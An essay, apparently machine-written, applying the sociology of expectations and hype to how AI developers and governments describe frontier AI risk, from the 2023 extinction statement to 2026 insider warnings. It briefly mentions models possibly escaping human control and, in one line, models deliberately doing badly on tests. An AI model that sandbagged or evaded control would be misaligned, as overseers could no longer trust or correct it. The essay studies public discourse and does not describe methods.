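# Hype, Expectations and the Description of Frontier AI Risks by Developers and Governments

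## What the question is, and which texts it concerns

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) both advertise it and warn about it. The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories held in May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Three of them ran companies that were competing to build the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

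The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI, collected the signatures for the sentence. Many came from academics, including specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology. The leaders of Meta, another large developer, had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The sentence is odd because of the executives who did sign. A later opinion piece, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, emphasises that they voluntarily grouped their own product with smallpox and thermonuclear war. Such warnings have continued, and in September 2026 new ones from inside the industry revived the argument over whether advanced models could escape human control, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

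### Why a warning is a puzzle

The sociology of expectations is the study of how claims about a technology's future shape what people do about it now. It took shape in the early 2000s, and the Expectations Network, a group of sociologists, economists and students of innovation, formed in 2002. Its members wrote about fields such as stem cells and nanotechnology, which had many prospects but few products. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes the approach's defining idea, that scholars should study how people use the future today to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, instead of trying to predict it. A scholar studying animal-to-human transplants this way would first ask who said they would succeed, to whom, and what the speaker gained by saying it, rather than whether they will succeed.

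These scholars mostly studied promises of benefits. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, the first function of a promise is to shape positive expectations, and the promise-maker's basic move is to tell an audience that it has a problem and he has the solution. One of the essay's examples is a 2004 speech in which a US trade official argued that halting nanotechnology would be unethical because the technology might feed the hungry and make the blind see. By this logic, a company that wants capital and freedom from restrictions should talk about its technology's benefits and let its opponents talk about the dangers.

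The theory does allow for alarm, but mostly from people other than those promoting the technology. Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, wrote that risk and opportunity inflate one another: the more anyone claims for biotechnology, the easier it is to imagine it going horribly wrong. In his account, enthusiasts make the claims and campaign groups and social movements voice the fear, whereas in May 2023 the same AI executives did both.

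A closer precedent is Tutton's *Promising pessimism* (2011), which examines biotechnology firms that presented gloomy futures alongside hopeful projections. However, those firms described risks to their own operations that might lose shareholders money, which are different in kind from the risk of human extinction.

One popular answer is that warnings of extinction can double as advertisements for the technology's extraordinary power, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. The suspicion is older than the statement. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, was already asking why pessimistic stories about AI had done so well. Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and turns them into fears. The obvious alternative is that the executives signed because they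 were worried. Both could be true of the same person, and readers cannot tell the signatories' motives from the sentence alone.

### What the words mean

In this literature, an expectation is a statement or picture of a technology's future that circulates among people who may act on it. A promissory statement is a claim about what a technology will do, made in a way that seeks support for it today.

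That use of "promise" regularly confuses outsiders. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* explains that a promise ordinarily involves an obligation, so a person who says "I promise to feed the cat" has to feed the cat. Sociologists of technology mean something nearer to potential, as in "a promising start". The blog post grew out of an exchange in which Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society, used the word for David Keith's claim that geoengineering would be cheap and technically easy. Keith could not see what he was supposed to have promised, and the passage in his book went straight on to the dangers of geoengineering. So a text can be promissory even if its author guarantees nothing and adds a warning, and whether it is depends a good deal on which part people repeat.

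A statement is performative when it helps to bring about what it describes. The classic case is a rumour that a bank is about to collapse, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and so causes the collapse. Promises about technology can work the same way, only more slowly. The usual reference is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises that paper's interest in how promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely that somebody delivers it.

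Hype means exaggerated claims about a technology's value, together with the public excitement that spreads them. According to Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, in *Technology hypes*, the word implies that attention and confidence rise and then fall, and that people are reacting inappropriately. That criticism is hard to justify at the time, because nobody can yet check the claim. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as "suspended between truth and falsity" for this reason. Showing that a claim was hype, rather than a forecast one dislikes, requires evidence that the speaker had no grounds for it or that later events proved it exaggerated.

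Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, so the models it covers change. Those that existed when Altman and the others signed left the frontier long ago. Frontier risk is the severe harm that frontier models might cause, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The boundaries of this category are unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many companies concentrate on models' capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or speeding up AI research, and on their propensities, such as deliberately doing badly on a test. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the chip company Nvidia lists discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A company's definition of frontier risk determines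 which harms it has to discuss as serious dangers.

### The texts and who reads them

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a launch post on its website, which customers, journalists and investors read to learn what the model does well. It also publishes a system card, which reports the company's tests of the model, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. "Model card" is an older name for much the same thing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies use the two terms loosely. Outside researchers, regulators and rival developers study system cards, as do journalists looking for alarming test results. Because the launch post and the system card describe the same model at the same time, comparing them shows which dangers the company covered at length in the card but chose not to mention to its customers.

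Other documents cover more than a single release. A safety framework is a developer's policy that sets capability thresholds and the precautions that each one triggers. A risk report is a periodic account of the dangers a company's models pose and how the company is handling them. The natural readers of both are regulators, independent evaluators and the company's own staff, who have to carry out the policy. Of these documents, the framework comes closest to a promise in the ordinary sense of a commitment to act, since it states in advance what the company will do if a model reaches a given capability.

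Chief executives also write long essays for the general public and for politicians. *The Compulsory Imaginary* treats these essays as a distinct type of text. The writers project the future of a whole civilisation and make specific technical claims that serve partly to make the larger picture believable. Their authority comes from being close to the technology, but they use that authority to make claims about matters well outside engineering.

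Listed companies in the United States describe the risks they face in the Form 10-K, an annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines 444 sentences about AI risk from filings for 2024, including those of the ten largest listed American technology firms, to see how closely the risks that companies disclose match the ones that worry society. The two may differ, because a filing covers risks to the company.

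Governments publish reports on what AI can do and how dangerous it may be, and they sign joint declarations at international summits, beginning with the one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Their readers are legislators, other governments and the companies that expect to face regulation. These texts are not a neutral check on the industry's. Konrad and Böhle's *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* describes research on smart energy meters in Britain, where the state judged other people's expectations but also promoted its own and maintained them as its energy goals shifted.

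Outsiders depend heavily on these documents. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's 1,000 largest companies say publicly about AI risks, calls public acknowledgement of these risks the major channel through which regulators, researchers and the public can evaluate what companies do. An estimated 62% of the companies acknowledged no AI risk. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, but this leaves open whether what they say is accurate.

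### Five questions

The general finding of the sociology of expectations is that promoters inflate a technology's prospects and push its social costs to the margin. Brown thought the exaggeration almost unavoidable, since a modest claim would not attract enough allies and investors. His main case was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. A member of the British body that oversaw the field told him and Michael that the harm to macaques in the experiments was "often underplayed", while the supposed benefits were "grossly overestimated". Whether the pattern holds for descriptions of danger from AI comes down to five questions:

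1. Do the texts inflate?
2. Do they leave out present costs?
3. Do they win resources or authority for the people who issue them?
4. Do they create obligations?
5. Does disappointment follow?

It is harder to show that a warning was exaggerated than that a promise was. If a company promises a cure and no cure arrives, the promise was exaggerated. But if a company warns that its model could help someone make a weapon, adds filters, and nobody makes the weapon, the warning may have been exaggerated, or it may have been correct and the filters worked. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence either way. Better evidence comes from tests of what a model can do, from incidents, and from forecasts that include a date and a number.

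Readers can check whether the texts address present harms, but the answer depends on how much they read. The one-sentence statement of 2023 mentions no harm that anyone was then suffering, but the Center's accompanying press release called it crucial to address the negative effects that people around the world already felt. Critics think lines like that carry little weight. Marché Arends, a South African journalist, told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, that talk of AI's future draws attention away from the workers who train the models, some of them for 25 cents an hour, and from the places where data centres strain the water supply. A fair test has to consider both what the documents include and what gets attention afterwards.

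Effects on resources and authority are difficult to trace for another reason. Large sums have gone into AI because of what the products do, so a rise in investment after a warning proves very little. Stronger evidence would be investors giving the danger as a reason to invest, or a legislature writing a company's own description of a risk into law. Obligations are easier to trace. The field's standard account is the promise-requirement cycle, in which a promise wins resources, becomes a goal that people must meet, and leads to new promises. A warning could work the same way if a company that announces a danger then has to show that it is guarding against it.

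Disappointment has a plain meaning for promises. Novartis withdrew its money from Imutran, the British xenotransplantation company, almost overnight. The Icelandic government had encouraged citizens to buy shares in the genetics company DeCode, and the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value. The meaning of disappointment is less clear for warnings. Most likely, an audience that has heard many alarms and seen no disaster would stop listening.

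This case differs in two ways from the ones on which scholars built the theory. First, the maker announces the danger, so the usual division of labour between promoters and critics breaks down. Second, the law now requires some of these statements. Sociologists of expectations mostly studied voluntary claims, for which it is reasonable to ask what the speaker hoped to gain. A company's motives are harder to infer when a statute or contract requires it to describe its risks, because it may be writing only what it must. Readers therefore need to know whether the company was obliged to make a given statement about danger.

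## How promises about a technology attract support and create obligations

The promise-requirement cycle, in which a freely made claim ends up binding the person who made it, comes from Van Lente's Dutch doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993). He looked for this pattern at three scales: a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race to build high-definition television, which he took to illustrate Western culture's general faith in technology.

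### From promise to requirement

The steps are easiest to see in the membrane case, which van Lente revisited in 1998 with his supervisor, Arie Rip. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and blocks others, as in kidney dialysis. Van Lente described how a "social world" of people and organisations formed around membranes. They treated the subject as a shared concern while the technology was still only a possibility.

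The cycle starts with a vague promise. Suppose a chemist says that membranes could separate industrial mixtures using far less energy than distillation does. Once enough people repeat this, it becomes part of a shared agenda. Companies, universities and ministries each assume that the others will work on membranes, and none of them wants to be left out. Somebody then has to specify what a useful membrane would do, such as how much liquid must pass through in an hour and how pure it must be. Researchers can use these specifications to write a proposal and win a budget. This gives them a protected space, in which they can work for a few years without anyone expecting a profit, but at the end they owe their funders a result.

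Audétat notes that the result can fall far short of the promise, provided that it persuades funders to pay for another round. Researchers ask for that round by making a new promise. Borup and Konrad (2004) write in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between what people promise and what they can build, but do not always do so.

The chemist's remark becomes an obligation, even without a contract, because other people have rearranged their budgets and careers around it. According to van Lente, as summarised in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021), they do so because a promise makes a new technology look essential and brings in allies and money. It also sets out roughly who will do what, which makes committing less risky. Borup and colleagues later treated this coordination as fundamental, arguing that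 shared expectations connect groups that otherwise have little to do with one another, and connect the work of a single laboratory with industry plans and national policy.

Joly and Le Renard's cases include an expensive technology, the fast breeder reactor. In 1954 French nuclear scientists returned from a study tour of the United States convinced that it was the most promising nuclear technology. It can use the common isotope of uranium, most of which ordinary reactors waste, and can regenerate its own fuel, so the scientists promised almost inexhaustible energy. They won funding for an experimental reactor, which General de Gaulle inaugurated in 1967, and then for a demonstration plant ten times its size, which reached full power in 1974. The next step was an industrial plant, Superphénix.

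By then, officials and executives who cared about returns on investment had gained influence, and they proposed a demanding cost target for any breeders that followed. In 1980 a senior manager at the national electricity company still told television viewers that the breeder was "the Liberty Tree for my children and my grandchildren". But the two camps were privately renegotiating the promise, and before Superphénix was finished they had redefined it as an early prototype that would lead to a cheaper design. In 1994, after seven years of interrupted operation, the government reclassified it as a research reactor, while maintaining that France might still need breeders in the very long term.

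This history makes it hard to say when a promise has failed. The expected date for abundant energy moved further into the future, and the description of the plant changed accordingly. But the obligation was real, because the cost target forced the engineers to change what they promised.

A public promise about a technology can create obligations that its maker did not choose, because opponents can also set requirements. Companies that promoted genetically modified (GM) corn in France said that biotechnology would feed the world in 2050, and they expected to set the terms on which farmers adopted it. After the "mad cow" crisis of 1996, they faced a hostile alliance led by a small farmers' union, and the public debate moved to labelling and whether GM and ordinary crops could grow side by side. This led to requirements the companies had not anticipated, such as preventing any transfer of pollen,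 and to new specifications, such as minimum distances between fields. The crop stopped spreading in France.

### What makes a promise believable

The French innovation scholar Pierre-Benoît Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, asks why people accept such promises. He calls the process an economy because it involves money, equipment and years of research as well as talk, and these commitments make the promise harder to abandon. In his account, a promise has to be legitimate, meaning that people see a good reason to give up other options and accept the uncertainty, and credible, meaning that they think the technology will work.

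Promoters gain legitimacy for a technology by presenting it as the solution to a problem, and they usually add that time is short. In Europe the standard reason for hurry is the fear of falling behind other regions. Joly saw a second reason gaining ground, the claim of moral duty, as in the US trade official's speech on nanotechnology. Appeals to progress work in a similar way. Van Lente (2000), in *Forceful Futures*, borrowed the word "ideograph" from the study of rhetoric for terms such as "progress" and "freedom", which a community honours without agreeing on what they mean. A speaker can therefore win approval by invoking such a term without defining it.

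More technical audiences judge whether a promise is credible. Joly's first condition is support among the core specialists, because a promise without it will not survive criticism from other scientists. Government agencies, companies and venture capitalists must then believe the promise too, and they judge it partly by the record and connections of whoever makes it. Patents help because they turn a scientific reputation into something investors can finance. Promoters also like to present a trend as a law of nature. The best-known case is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Joly points out that such laws are man-made.

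Promises about a technology are hard to make both legitimate and credible. Joly and Le Renard explain that legitimacy requires something radically new, while credibility comes from experience, which a radical novelty lacks. Promoters often respond by telling different audiences different things. They tell investors and patent offices that genetic modification will create a new society, but tell worried citizens that people have been altering plants all along, which gives anyone who hears both claims a reason to distrust the promoters.

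Hybrid corn, which French farmers took up after the Second World War, shows how much easier a modest promise is to keep. The government planned to raise yields from 1,500 to 2,000 kilograms per hectare between 1948 and 1952. Advocates could point to American experience, and they grew the hybrids beside traditional varieties at village agricultural contests, where farmers could compare them. Productivity rose far more than anyone had expected, though farmers also had help. Banks lent money to those who switched, the state supported high prices, and fertilisers and machinery made the new plants more productive.

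Joly and Le Renard think the difference between the two kinds of corn is partly due to when each was promoted. When most people believed in progress, promoters had little need to exaggerate. Since the 1970s the public has become warier of new technology, and promoters have made bigger claims to compensate. This explanation is plausible, but four cases from one country cannot establish it, and one of them complicates it. Publicly funded trials of "smart" electricity grids, which began around 2010, met little opposition, apparently because the organisers treated the technology as something for local participants to work out together.

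### Who is certain, and who pays

Brown and Michael studied how people's expectations change after a disappointment. They gathered documents on xenotransplantation going back two decades or more, interviewed researchers, surgeons, policymakers and others close to the field, and held focus groups with members of the public. They asked interviewees what they had once expected of the technology, and then whether newer fields such as stem cells would follow the same course. This let them compare remembered expectations with current ones, often from the same person.

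By all these accounts, people in the early 1990s thought the rest would be easy once surgeons could prevent hyperacute rejection, the recipient's immediate immune attack on the organ. One researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would automatically get a pig heart at the age of fifty. Such recollections are weak evidence because, as Brown and Michael warn, people tend to adjust what they remember expecting to fit what happened. But a leading British company had foreseen clinical trials in 1996, which suggests that the optimism was real.

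The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cell research would meet the same problems as xenotransplantation. A kidney surgeon admitted that he and many colleagues had not realised how long xenotransplantation would take. He still expected stem cells to move quickly because, he said, putting a pig's kidney into a person is "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh expected stem cell researchers to hit the "same brick walls", because scientists in every new field need money and "the pressure is to hype".

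Brown and Michael explained the disagreement with the certainty trough, a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in his history of nuclear missile guidance. Doubt is lowest at a middle distance from the research, among users who rely on the knowledge but have not seen it being made. The people who produce the knowledge have serious doubts because they have seen how much can go wrong in a laboratory. Outsiders also have serious doubts, because they favour a rival technology or object on moral grounds. In xenotransplantation, the trough had narrowed over the years as users learned of the difficulties.

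Scientists close to the work sometimes make the boldest claims, which seems to contradict the model. Brown and Michael reply that one person can occupy two positions. A scientist may be cautious about her results as a researcher, but as an entrepreneur she uses them to attract investment and speaks with a user's certainty, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. This seems plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because both cautious and confident scientists fit it. A better test would compare what the same people tell colleagues with what they tell investors during the same period, much as one can compare an AI developer's system card with its launch post.

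Entrepreneurs rarely bear the losses that result from confident promises about a technology. They gain as soon as the share price rises, but if the technology fails years later, the loss falls on investors, patients and public bodies. Brown and Michael write that by then the entrepreneurs have moved on to newer speculative fields, and conclude that very little restrains exaggeration.

Patients are especially vulnerable to promises about a technology. Joly describes how supporters of GM crops in France accused their opponents of keeping medicine from children with cystic fibrosis, because one modified corn plant would produce an enzyme for treating the disease. It then emerged that the enzyme did not have to come from GM plants.

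### Visions without a single author

Joly and Le Renard distinguish promises from sociotechnical imaginaries by noting that a promise has a maker and an audience, whom they call "future makers" and "future takers". A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, publicly performed vision of a future society reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Their definition, as quoted by Audétat, describes these visions as "institutionally stabilized", meaning that laws, agencies and budgets are already based on the vision, so no single promoter has to argue for it. The French breeder programme seems to have involved both. The engineers had to persuade the state that they could deliver abundant fuel, but not that France should recover the grandeur it had lost in the war.

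Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist of science, added the term "vanguard vision" for a future that a small group pursues before wider society has accepted it. His example was the early advocates of synthetic biology. A vanguard vision may become an imaginary if enough institutions adopt it. An expectation can be much narrower than either, such as one about a single device or the date of a trial.

Jasanoff and Kim defined imaginaries as visions of "desirable futures". Audétat doubts that the future has to be desirable. Borup and Konrad thought that optimistic expectations prevailed in most fields, but allowed that pessimistic ones might dominate a field for a time.

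### When nobody insists on delivery

Audétat and Rip use the phrase "regime of promising" for the competitive system in which researchers now have to make promises to work at all. Competitive research funding, the number of researchers applying for it, and media demand for breakthroughs all contribute to this system. An estimated 13 to 17% of applicants succeeded in the 2010s.

In Ulrike Felt's study of high-temperature superconductivity in the late 1980s, which Audétat retells, physicists who were short of money sought publicity and used the press coverage to bargain, and officials could cite the same coverage to justify their decisions. This did not happen everywhere. American newspapers wrote about technological dreams and the race with Japan, while the press in Switzerland, Germany and Austria kept more to technical detail, even though an important discovery had come from a laboratory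 in Zurich. Felt found that scientists in those countries saw no need to inform a wider public. The amount of hype therefore depended less on the discovery than on how scientists got their funding.

The European Union's Flagship scheme gave about a billion euros to promising fields, and the Human Brain Project won a share after what Audétat calls a campaign of promising. Rip thinks the regime is not an institution and could collapse if it lost any of its sources, for instance if funders lost trust and began to demand proof of concept before paying.

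Under these conditions the promise-requirement cycle sometimes breaks down. Some researchers deliver results but lose their funding after a round or two because the work does not attract venture capitalists or threatens an established business. Others keep their funding without producing the promised breakthrough, as if they could postpone the obligation indefinitely. Audétat adds that when a field disappoints, its promoters usually just withdraw from public attention. Fraud cases such as that of Theranos, the blood-testing company whose managers went to prison, are rare exceptions. Joly partly blames the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, which makes disappointment look like a natural stage for which nobody is responsible.

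These cases show a limit of van Lente's theory. A promise seems to create an obligation only if somebody can check the result and has the power to withdraw support. The French officials who questioned the breeder's costs could do both. Applying the theory to AI companies' warnings requires asking who can check the results and withdraw support.

### A performative statement can be true

A statement is performative if it influences events, whether or not it is accurate. Moore's law held for decades partly because chip makers planned their work around it. Alarming visions of the future can also influence events. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) imagined a war fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and according to Audétat it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that the Nazis might build such a bomb first. The novel was also right that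 such a weapon was possible.

Sceptics' statements also have effects. Brown and Michael point out that the Roslin researcher's doubts about stem cells were an obstacle to the people promoting the technology. If having such effects discredited a claim, it would discredit his doubts as well as the hopes he was criticising.

Supporting a technology may have been a bad choice even if it delivers what was promised. Joly argues that early commitments deprive alternatives of resources, as when research on GM plants crowded out research on ecological farming. He accepts that nobody can know whether the neglected alternative would have done better. He objects to how people chose, and his objection would hold even if every claim for GM plants had been accurate.

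The field's general finding that promoters inflate a technology's prospects is a claim about accuracy. It rests mostly on case studies, often of recent fields with spectacular promises, such as gene therapy and nanotechnology. Joly and Le Renard studied hybrid corn and the breeder reactor partly because other scholars had neglected early promises about older technologies. At least one of the promises they studied came true. Brown conceded that he might have exaggerated how much people in the life sciences lurch between hype and disappointment. This record is a good reason to check what promoters say about a technology, but it cannot show that any particular claim is false.

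## The hype cycle, and how attention to AI risk has risen and fallen

Joly blames the hype cycle chart for making disappointment look natural. The chart is widely copied in business, and Gartner, an American firm that advises companies on information technology, publishes it every year. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the firm, drew the first version in 1995 for a single research report. Her colleagues then began to put technologies from their own fields on the same curve. It became famous after one of them used it in 1999 to predict the crash in internet shares.

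Gartner's curve has five phases. A "technology trigger", such as a prototype or a launch, gets press coverage, though there may be nothing to buy yet. Expectations then climb to the "peak of inflated expectations". In the "trough of disillusionment", early projects fail, reporters lose interest and weak suppliers close. On the "slope of enlightenment", the surviving suppliers improve their products and customers learn what they are good for. Ordinary companies adopt the technology at the "plateau of productivity". Fenn took the style of these names from John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, a seventeenth-century allegory of a Christian's journey to heaven that, like the curve, ends in success.

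Gartner's hype cycle chart plots expectations, without a unit, against time, without dates. Analysts judge how far along a technology is and put a dot on the line. In August 2016, for example, they put machine learning at the peak, with blockchain and smart robots close behind (Bushell-Embling, 2016, *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*). The dots move from year to year, but the line keeps its shape, so Gartner can drop a technology from the chart but can't show one that took a different route.

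Gartner presents the chart as a guide to timing. Clients who tolerate risk may buy early, and more cautious ones can wait for a sound comparison of costs and benefits. The advice is useful only if technologies tend to follow the curve.

### Testing the curve

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed Gartner's reports on the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and tested three of them: tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They used counts of news articles to measure each technology's visibility and counts of internet searches to measure users' interest. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could work with measured quantities. The test covered only three technologies from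 one sector, and it is stronger evidence against the way Gartner places technologies on the curve than against the general idea that enthusiasm rises and falls.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They still proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how a technology matures.

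Other checks suggest that few technologies go through the full hype cycle. In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many succeed without those swings. Of those that fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never come out. In 2013 Harro van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that the pattern of hype differed a good deal among the three.

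Brown and Michael raised a more basic objection, that the story of rise and fall is circular. Nobody can identify a peak until expectations have dropped. People then call the earlier enthusiasm hype and cite that hype to explain the drop. If expectations had kept rising, people would have called the same enthusiasm foresight. The story therefore fits every technology in hindsight but does little to help someone decide today whether the excitement is justified.

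Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argued in 2026 that social dynamics alone can produce the whole hype cycle curve, including the upward slope at the end, even if the technology does not mature. If they are right, revivals and slumps in interest are weak evidence of whether the technology has improved or failed.

### The firm that draws the curve

Gartner also influences the markets it charts. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call firms like Gartner "promissory organisations" because they publish forecasts and judge the promises of others. One of them spent almost a year with the team that was buying a customer-management system for an English council, which they call Melchester. The team's preferred supplier was a two-year-old company that nobody there had heard of, so a manager telephoned Gartner. None of its analysts in Britain or the United States knew of the company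 either, and Gartner wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests.

The supplier replied that Gartner had no category for the kind of product it sold. Another Gartner analyst then met the company, was impressed, and told the council not to give too much weight to the company's obscurity. By then the sceptics on the team had enough to argue against the supplier, and the council dropped it.

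Pollock and Williams also watched a Gartner analyst go through his old forecasts in front of more than 200 people at a conference. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. He asked who thought this had happened, and very few hands went up. When he asked who had a large share of courses taught partly online, a few more hands rose, and he said that part of the forecast was coming true. The audience laughed when he reminded them of another forecast, that a new virtual university would have a dramatic effect on higher education, but these failures do not seem to have harmed Gartner.

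Gartner takes much more care over its "Magic Quadrant", a chart that ranks suppliers and can win or lose them customers. A senior analyst said that as many as 16 or 17 colleagues might review a controversial document. Pollock and Williams conclude that forecasters are held to account for some claims much more than for others. A bold remark about the distant future attracts attention and is soon forgotten, whereas a judgement on a particular product has to be defended against complaints from the people it affects. The same is true of statements about AI danger. An executive who says that AI might one day end humanity has little to defend in any given year, but a company that reports what its latest model did in a test can be proved wrong by anyone who repeats the test.

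A few episodes, some found by luck, show that Gartner's opinions can sway a purchase. None of them concerns the hype cycle itself, so they do not show that placing a technology at the peak or in the trough moves an industry.

A theory can be performative, changing behaviour so that the world fits it better. It can also change behaviour so that the world fits it worse, which Donald MacKenzie, the sociologist behind the certainty trough, calls counter-performativity. Gartner's trough could have either effect. Buyers who expect disappointment may hold back and so cause it, or they may choose more carefully and avoid it. People who warn of a catastrophe generally hope their warning will be counter-performative, leading others to prevent what it describes.

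### The scare about jobs

Talk of danger from AI has also risen and fallen. One wave, from about 2013 to 2018, concerned jobs. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored 702 occupations by how easily computers could take them over, and estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that many jobs rated high-risk include tasks that are hard to automate. Working from tasks instead of occupations, they put the share at 9%.

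Audétat was speaking at a high school in 2017 when a boy of about 16 asked whether he had seen *WALL-E*, a film in which robots do everything. The boy expected the same to happen soon. He said that what he was learning would be useless and that he would be left "without a job or a place in society". Audétat argues that a vision is compelling to investors and officials partly because it is popular, and that alarm, like enthusiasm, can make it popular.

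The best numbers on press attention come from *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), which counted articles with AI as a main subject in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015, after which the number rose steadily, peaked in 2019, fell back, and shot up in 2023. The 2019 peak came three years after Gartner put machine learning at the top of its curve, and the 2023 surge was bigger. The two measures differ because Gartner was charting one branch of AI, and press coverage is only part of what Gartner means by expectations. Even so, these newspapers' interest in AI did not follow a curve with a single peak.

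The counts cover every kind of AI story, so they don't show how much of the coverage was about fears of job losses. Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code all 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, during the dip in coverage before ChatGPT, in which AI was a central topic. Only five mentioned fears of mass job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. More than half mentioned AI's technical limitations, and some welcomed these limitations on the grounds that slow progress preserved jobs and that AI could support programmers without replacing them.

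Their test for hype requires both grandiose language and rising coverage. The language that year was not grandiose, and whether coverage had risen depended on the comparison, because there were fewer articles than in 2019 but many more than in the early 2010s. They call the period one of "disillusionment", following Ruef and Markard's work on technologies after a hype. Expectations remained more positive than negative, but well short of extravagant. Coverage of the jobs scare had probably fallen a long way by then, but the fall can't be measured from the study because nobody coded articles from 2016 or 2017 in the same way.

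The tone of an article depended heavily on the reporter's sources. Of the articles whose sources all had a stake in the product, 71% stressed benefits, compared with 12% of articles in which no source had a stake. Of the 32 articles that cited a former employee of a technology company, 56% mainly stressed costs. The sociology of expectations would predict this pattern, in which people invested in the product praise it and former employees criticise it.

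### Extinction, in 2023 and 2026

The surge of 2023 followed OpenAI's release of its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May. Fears about survival replaced fears about jobs, at least in the most prominent news stories. It is hard to tell how much of the extra coverage was about danger. According to Vicsek and colleagues, some studies of the period found more emphasis on risk than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. Most of these studies looked only at headlines or parts of articles because there were so many articles. Millions of people were also trying ChatGPT, which would have drawn heavy coverage even without warnings about extinction.

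The rise in attention in September 2026 had a clearer trigger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought their researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

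Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate for which his post gave no calculation. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

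Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He told her that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher company valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried that it would.

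*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that days earlier, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had already said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. OpenAI had also just released its GPT-6 Astra model and announced a solution to one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (SMC Spain, 2026), a write-up of a press briefing, describes a resurgence of the most optimistic and the most pessimistic predictions in the same few weeks. Several chief executives again called for a halt or slowdown. At the briefing, the computer scientist Senén Barro answered that there was no basis for claiming that humanity was on the brink of an existential risk, though he thought cybersecurity and weak regulation were clear causes for concern.

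These warnings differed from those of 2023 in their detail and in who made them. Hubinger gave a date and a probability, while the statement of May 2023 gave neither. Critical former employees were familiar from the coverage of 2021 and 2022, but it was less usual for a senior colleague who was staying to agree with one in public, so the split between insiders who praise and former employees who criticise did not hold.

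### Does alarm follow the curve?

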